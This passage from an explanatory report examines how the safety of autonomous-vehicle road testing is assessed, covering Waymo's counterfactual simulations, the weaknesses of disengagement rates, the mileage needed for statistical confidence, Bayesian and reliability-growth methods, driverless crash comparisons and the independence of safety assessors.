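Several standards cover parts of this safety case, though they are usually voluntary. SAE International's J3018, revised in 2020, gives guidance on testing prototypes on public roads. The British Standards Institution's PAS 1884, published in 2021, is a guide to safety operators in automated-vehicle trials. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address, but it covers products that work without human supervision, so it is more relevant to the driverless vehicle than to the test operator.

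In a 2026 keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, a researcher at City St George's, University of London, cites the 2023 edition of UL 4600. He points out that ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers electrical and electronic components and not the automated vehicle as a whole. A developer could therefore comply with ISO 26262 without making any argument about whether its operators can catch the software's mistakes.

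California's rules of April 2026 legally require a developer seeking a permit to provide a structured safety case for its hardware, software and operations (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Because the safety case must cover operations, the state could ask how a company supervises its test drivers. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the California DMV is phasing in others. Robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

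The safety case matters because a clean record over California's required mileage is weak evidence of safety. If a light vehicle covers the required 50,000 miles without a crash, its developer can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once every 16,700 miles. That limit is about 30 times the rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. For a heavy vehicle that covers 500,000 miles without a crash, the limit is about three times the reported crash rate. In the first testing phase, these limits apply only to the vehicle with a safety driver on board.

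### What an intervention hides

To predict how a car will behave without an operator, a developer has to estimate what would have happened without each takeover. Waymo does this with the counterfactual simulations described earlier. On one of its test drives around Phoenix, for example, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the operator took over. In simulation, the software predicted that the truck would enter the car's lane and braked fully, but the two vehicles still collided after the car had slowed from 44 to 31 mph.

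Over the study's 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and simulations showed that another 27 would have occurred if the operator had not taken over. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the operator's intervention, so Schwall and colleagues count them by their simulated outcomes. This gives the earlier totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
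|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Operators could do little about drivers who hit the car from behind, but they prevented or softened nearly every angled contact. Anyone who looked only at the actual contacts would have concluded that the car's main problem was rear-end collisions, and would have missed five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles.

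These results depend on Waymo's models of how other people behave. In the models, a person begins to react when events differ from what they expected, then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated the models on real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses different ones for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. In this study, each model produced a single response to a given situation, although real people's responses vary.

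A simulation that gives the other driver only one possible response can miss collisions. Suppose a test car brakes from 30 mph at 6 metres per second squared, with another car 1.5 seconds behind. If the following driver brakes equally hard, responding within 1.5 seconds avoids contact, but responding after 2 seconds leads to an impact at about 20 mph. A simulated driver who always responds in 1.2 seconds would never hit the test car. If one real driver in ten took 2 seconds, 100 such events would include about ten collisions that the simulation missed. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities to a range of responses.

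An assumption in a simulation can also make the car look worse. One operator encountered a driver coming the wrong way late at night. In a simulation of the encounter, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no contact.

The simulations also leave out any second collision after the first impact, but this matters in only a small share of crashes. Early takeovers, before the danger develops, are a harder problem. The simulation covers only the next few seconds, and the further it runs, the more it depends on the behaviour models rather than the recording. A careful operator's interventions may therefore be the hardest to evaluate. Outsiders cannot easily try other assumptions because the models are proprietary.

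### Why disengagement rates mislead

Outsiders without access to a company's simulations have often counted disengagements instead. Most disengagements are harmless, and the count omits failures that operators miss. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) adds that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety can be dangerous, because it gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car.

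Suppose a car has one hazardous failure every 10,000 miles, and its operators take over another 99 times in that distance as a precaution. If managers tell them to cut the precautionary takeovers to 49, the disengagement rate halves and the car looks twice as good, although the software is the same. But the operators now wait longer before acting, so they will probably catch fewer of the real failures, which puts the public at greater risk.

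When a company encourages caution, its test drivers' prudent takeovers make the software look unreliable. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives the overreporting of routine takeovers as a reason for replacing disengagement reports. The new reports of system failures avoid much of this overreporting, but they still depend on the test driver to notice the failure and on the company to classify it.

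### How many miles are enough

Counting crashes avoids these problems, but deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to say anything about them. The calculation is the same as for seeded failures, with miles in place of failures. To show with confidence *C* that the chance of a death in each mile is below *F*, a car must drive *n* miles without one:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

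Estimating a fatality rate precisely takes much more driving than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a researcher would have to observe about 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles. Testing for less serious events takes less driving. With Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

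The calculation assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but a test programme continually changes the software. Miles driven with an operator also measure the safety of the car and operator together. If operators catch nine out of ten potentially fatal failures, 275 million miles without a death show only that the software alone would cause fewer than about 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The developer can make even this weaker claim only if it knows what share of these failures operators miss.

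### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A developer usually knows something about its car before road testing begins. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as the car drives more miles. However, nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car. A developer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that this car meets our target", but not the exact shape of the distribution.

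Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the statement. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a developer that aims for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If no deaths occur, the worst prior allows only two possibilities: the car just meets the target, or its rate is just above the human one. The final odds that the car is safer than human drivers are then:

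final odds = prior odds × e^(*n* × (human rate − target rate))

A developer with 90% prior confidence starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The test miles must slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the developer starts with 10% confidence, the miles must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. Both mileage figures come from Zhao and colleagues. The table's last row and its column for one death apply the same methods to other cases.

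| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical calculation | 275 million | About 435 million |
| Conservative inference, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | About 2.0 billion |
| Conservative inference, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | About 1.6 billion |
| Conservative inference, 95% prior confidence | None | About 1.5 billion |

The last row shows how much the prior matters. A developer that is already 95% confident needs no road test to claim 95% confidence. The method prevents the developer from adding unjustified details to its prior, but it cannot check whether the 95% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. They acknowledge that the problem of supporting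 a strong enough prior remains unsolved.

One death changes the result drastically because the worst prior is then one in which a car that meets the target almost never kills anyone. Zhao and colleagues set a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, so under this prior a single death is overwhelming evidence that the car has missed its target. A developer might reasonably reply that its car was never going to be that safe. Popov criticises this sensitivity, saying that even one or two accidents can make the method's predictions too pessimistic to be useful.

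He also objects to using one crash rate for all conditions. He divides driving into operating conditions, each with its own crash rate, and estimates how often the car meets each one. In his small worked example, conservative inference was slightly more optimistic than this fuller model when there had been no accidents, so it is not always conservative.

The fuller model can also predict a higher crash rate after crash-free miles if the car starts to spend more time in conditions where it has had little testing. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in dry weather and ten times per million in rain. If 10% of its miles are in rain, it crashes 1.9 times per million miles overall. If it moves to a city where 40% are in rain, the rate rises to 4.6 without any change in the car. A developer that pools its miles from several cities would not predict this increase. The drawback of the fuller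 model is that it divides an already small number of crashes among many conditions.

### Forecasting the next disengagement

The methods above treat the car as unchanging, but software reliability-growth models are designed to account for its improvement. They assume that each fault causes failures at random until engineers find and fix it, so the distance between failures tends to grow. The models fit a curve to past distances to predict the next one.

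Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to the 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. Waymo gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage, and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, every model predicted how far the cars would travel before the next one.

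The models gave different forecasts, so the researchers compared their past forecasts with what had happened. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, one should occur within that distance about 30% of the time. Most models' forecasts had been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers used these errors to recalibrate the models, which brought most of the forecasts close together. By the end, the best estimate was that the cars had an even chance of going about 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

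Such forecasts can help a company plan its testing, for example by estimating how many more miles it must drive to record another 100 disengagements. But they cannot show that the car is safe. Disengagement counts have their own weaknesses, and because the model extends the past trend, its forecasts will not reflect an update that has made the software worse until new failures appear.

An overall trend in disengagements can also hide differences between their causes. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) separated disengagements by cause for Waymo cars that entered service with test drivers between April 2019 and November 2022. In a group of cars that started at about the same time, disengagements due to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then fell markedly after about six months. Disengagements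 due to perception failures, where a sensor system did not detect objects accurately, did not show the same improvement. They became more frequent per mile once cars had driven more than about 18,000 miles.

A standard growth curve fitted the software data so poorly that Jäger and colleagues did not use it for forecasts. They also had no record of which software version each car was running, and assumed that all the cars in the group received updates together. The perception result might reflect ageing sensors, harder routes or more attentive operators. The company could presumably tell these explanations apart using its own logs, but outside readers cannot do so from the public reports.

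### Whether driverless results bore out the tests

Removing the operator directly tests the predictions. According to Axios, Waymo's own latest peer-reviewed research, covering more than 220 million driverless miles, reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The mileage is still below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require for a claim about deaths, and their figure assumes that no deaths occur.

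The insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion with different methods. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the preprint that reported the 68% reduction mentioned earlier, started from 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents from all companies. The researchers then excluded incidents that occurred on private property or under manual control, were not really crashes, or lacked a usable description, which left 736. For each of these, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand name.

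Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though it had driven very few miles there.

The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable are subjective, but they agree reasonably well with outside evidence. Federal records list police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of the others. The Waymo and human figures both exclude freeways. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a car safe in every sense. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduced the number of people who could be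 hurt.

Jäger and colleagues compared Waymo with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash every 15,414 miles. They assumed these drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, or one every 30,829 miles. By February 2024 Waymo had driven 1.24 million driverless miles there, and the researchers judged its cars at fault in five crashes. Their formula gives Waymo a rate no worse than one at-fault crash every 118,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Assigning fault from brief crash reports is uncertain, but it would take many mistakes to close a gap that large.

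These results show that Waymo's driverless cars perform well, but they don't necessarily show that its tests predicted this. One way to check is to compare the types of crash in Waymo's 2020 paper with those in its later driverless operation.

| | Number | Rear-end | Angled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contacts, 2019 and 2020 | 18 | 78% | 6% |
| Actual and simulated contacts, 2019 and 2020 | 47 | 34% | 32% |
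| Driverless crashes, 2021 to 2024 | 64 | 30% | 36% |

The test results match the mix of later driverless crashes far better when they include the simulated contacts than when they include only the actual ones. This is encouraging evidence for counterfactual simulation, but the comparison is loose. The driverless crashes happened in more cities and with newer software, and they exclude trivial contacts, which the test figures include. Among the 17 test contacts that carried some risk of injury, 65% are angled and 24% are rear-end, which is a poorer match.

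Crash rates offer another rough check. Those 17 contacts amount to 2.8 per million miles, but only 0.6 per million actually happened, and the rest were simulated. Waymo's later driverless rate in Phoenix fell between the two, at 1.1 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Because the categories differ and the software had improved, the comparison cannot establish how accurate the simulations were, but it suggests that they did not badly underestimate the danger.

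Removing the operator can also expose failures that testing missed, as happened at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. An operator in the car would probably have kept it still after the impact, so testing with operators could easily have left this failure undiscovered. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes at Cruise, but could not calculate a crash rate because the company had not published the mileage they needed.

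This check works only for programmes that went driverless and publish their miles. Developers presumably remove operators when their tests look good, so we never learn whether the bleaker predictions of other programmes were right. The check also comes late, because the public must already be sharing the road with driverless cars. It does not measure the risk during testing either, so we cannot infer from Waymo's good driverless record how often its operators missed a failure in 2019.

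### Who judges the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result or depends on their data. Waymo employees wrote the 2020 paper using the company's logs and models. The insurers behind the crash comparison have reason to want an accurate answer, but their researchers relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that companies wrote and partly redacted. The researchers want the federal government to require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for supervised and driverless driving. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for test programmes that still use operators.

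After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA then evaluate whether the safeguards were adequate, including the monitoring of operators. NHTSA (2020) declined in a March 2020 letter, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. The letter lists the topics a voluntary assessment should cover, from cybersecurity to consumer education, but omits the supervision of test operators, which failed in Tempe.

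The NTSB was still asking for action in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to a proposed federal framework. In June 2026, NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open. The NTSB had also urged Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would manage inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. In 2019 it criticised the state for taking no such step since the crash. California's permits and safety cases come closer to what the NTSB wanted, but they apply only in that state.

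A government review is only one form of independence. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the car launches on time and will fire an assessor who refuses to approve it. Even an honest person would find it hard to say no. The pressure can also be subtler, as when the assessor holds stock options that will be worthless if the launch fails.

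The levels of independence in ISO 26262 do not fully deal with this. Depending on the level, the reviewer must be a different person from whoever did the work, or come from a different team or department, but both may still report to the same chief executive. Koopman's definition requires reviewers to be technically competent and to have no substantial incentive to reach a particular verdict. He notes that UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, to have played no part in the development, and to have a sufficiently separate management chain. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit the assessors' independence.

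Koopman treats the choice between internal and external assessors as a separate question, but an employee with stock options would struggle to meet his definition. An outside firm has a similar but weaker conflict of interest if the developer pays it and can replace it the next year. Accreditation helps because a firm that approves unsafe cars could lose it. The assessor's power also matters. Koopman suggests asking whether a company's safety advisory board can veto a release, because a board that managers may ignore is no substitute for an independent assessment. If release requires a favourable assessment, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to satisfy the assessor.

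No developer seems to have answered this argument directly. The industry has been more willing to support data sharing and state oversight than to give outsiders a veto. Waymo told Axios that it supports stronger reporting requirements, and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association has proposed a national data repository. In CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an executive at Kodiak AI, a self-driving truck company, praised the state's new rules for combining innovation with strong state oversight.

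The best objection to compulsory assessment is still the one in NHTSA's letter, that nobody has agreed on what counts as a good result. An assessor who lacks a clear standard may approve whatever is well documented, or delay a car that would save lives. This justifies caution about setting a pass mark for the software, but much less caution about assessing the test programme. Even without an agreed crash threshold, an outside assessor can watch operator video from randomly chosen shifts, rerun a sample of Waymo-style simulations with slower human drivers, or run a seeded-failure test and report the misses. Developers could allow all of this now, and a regulator could require them to publish the results.
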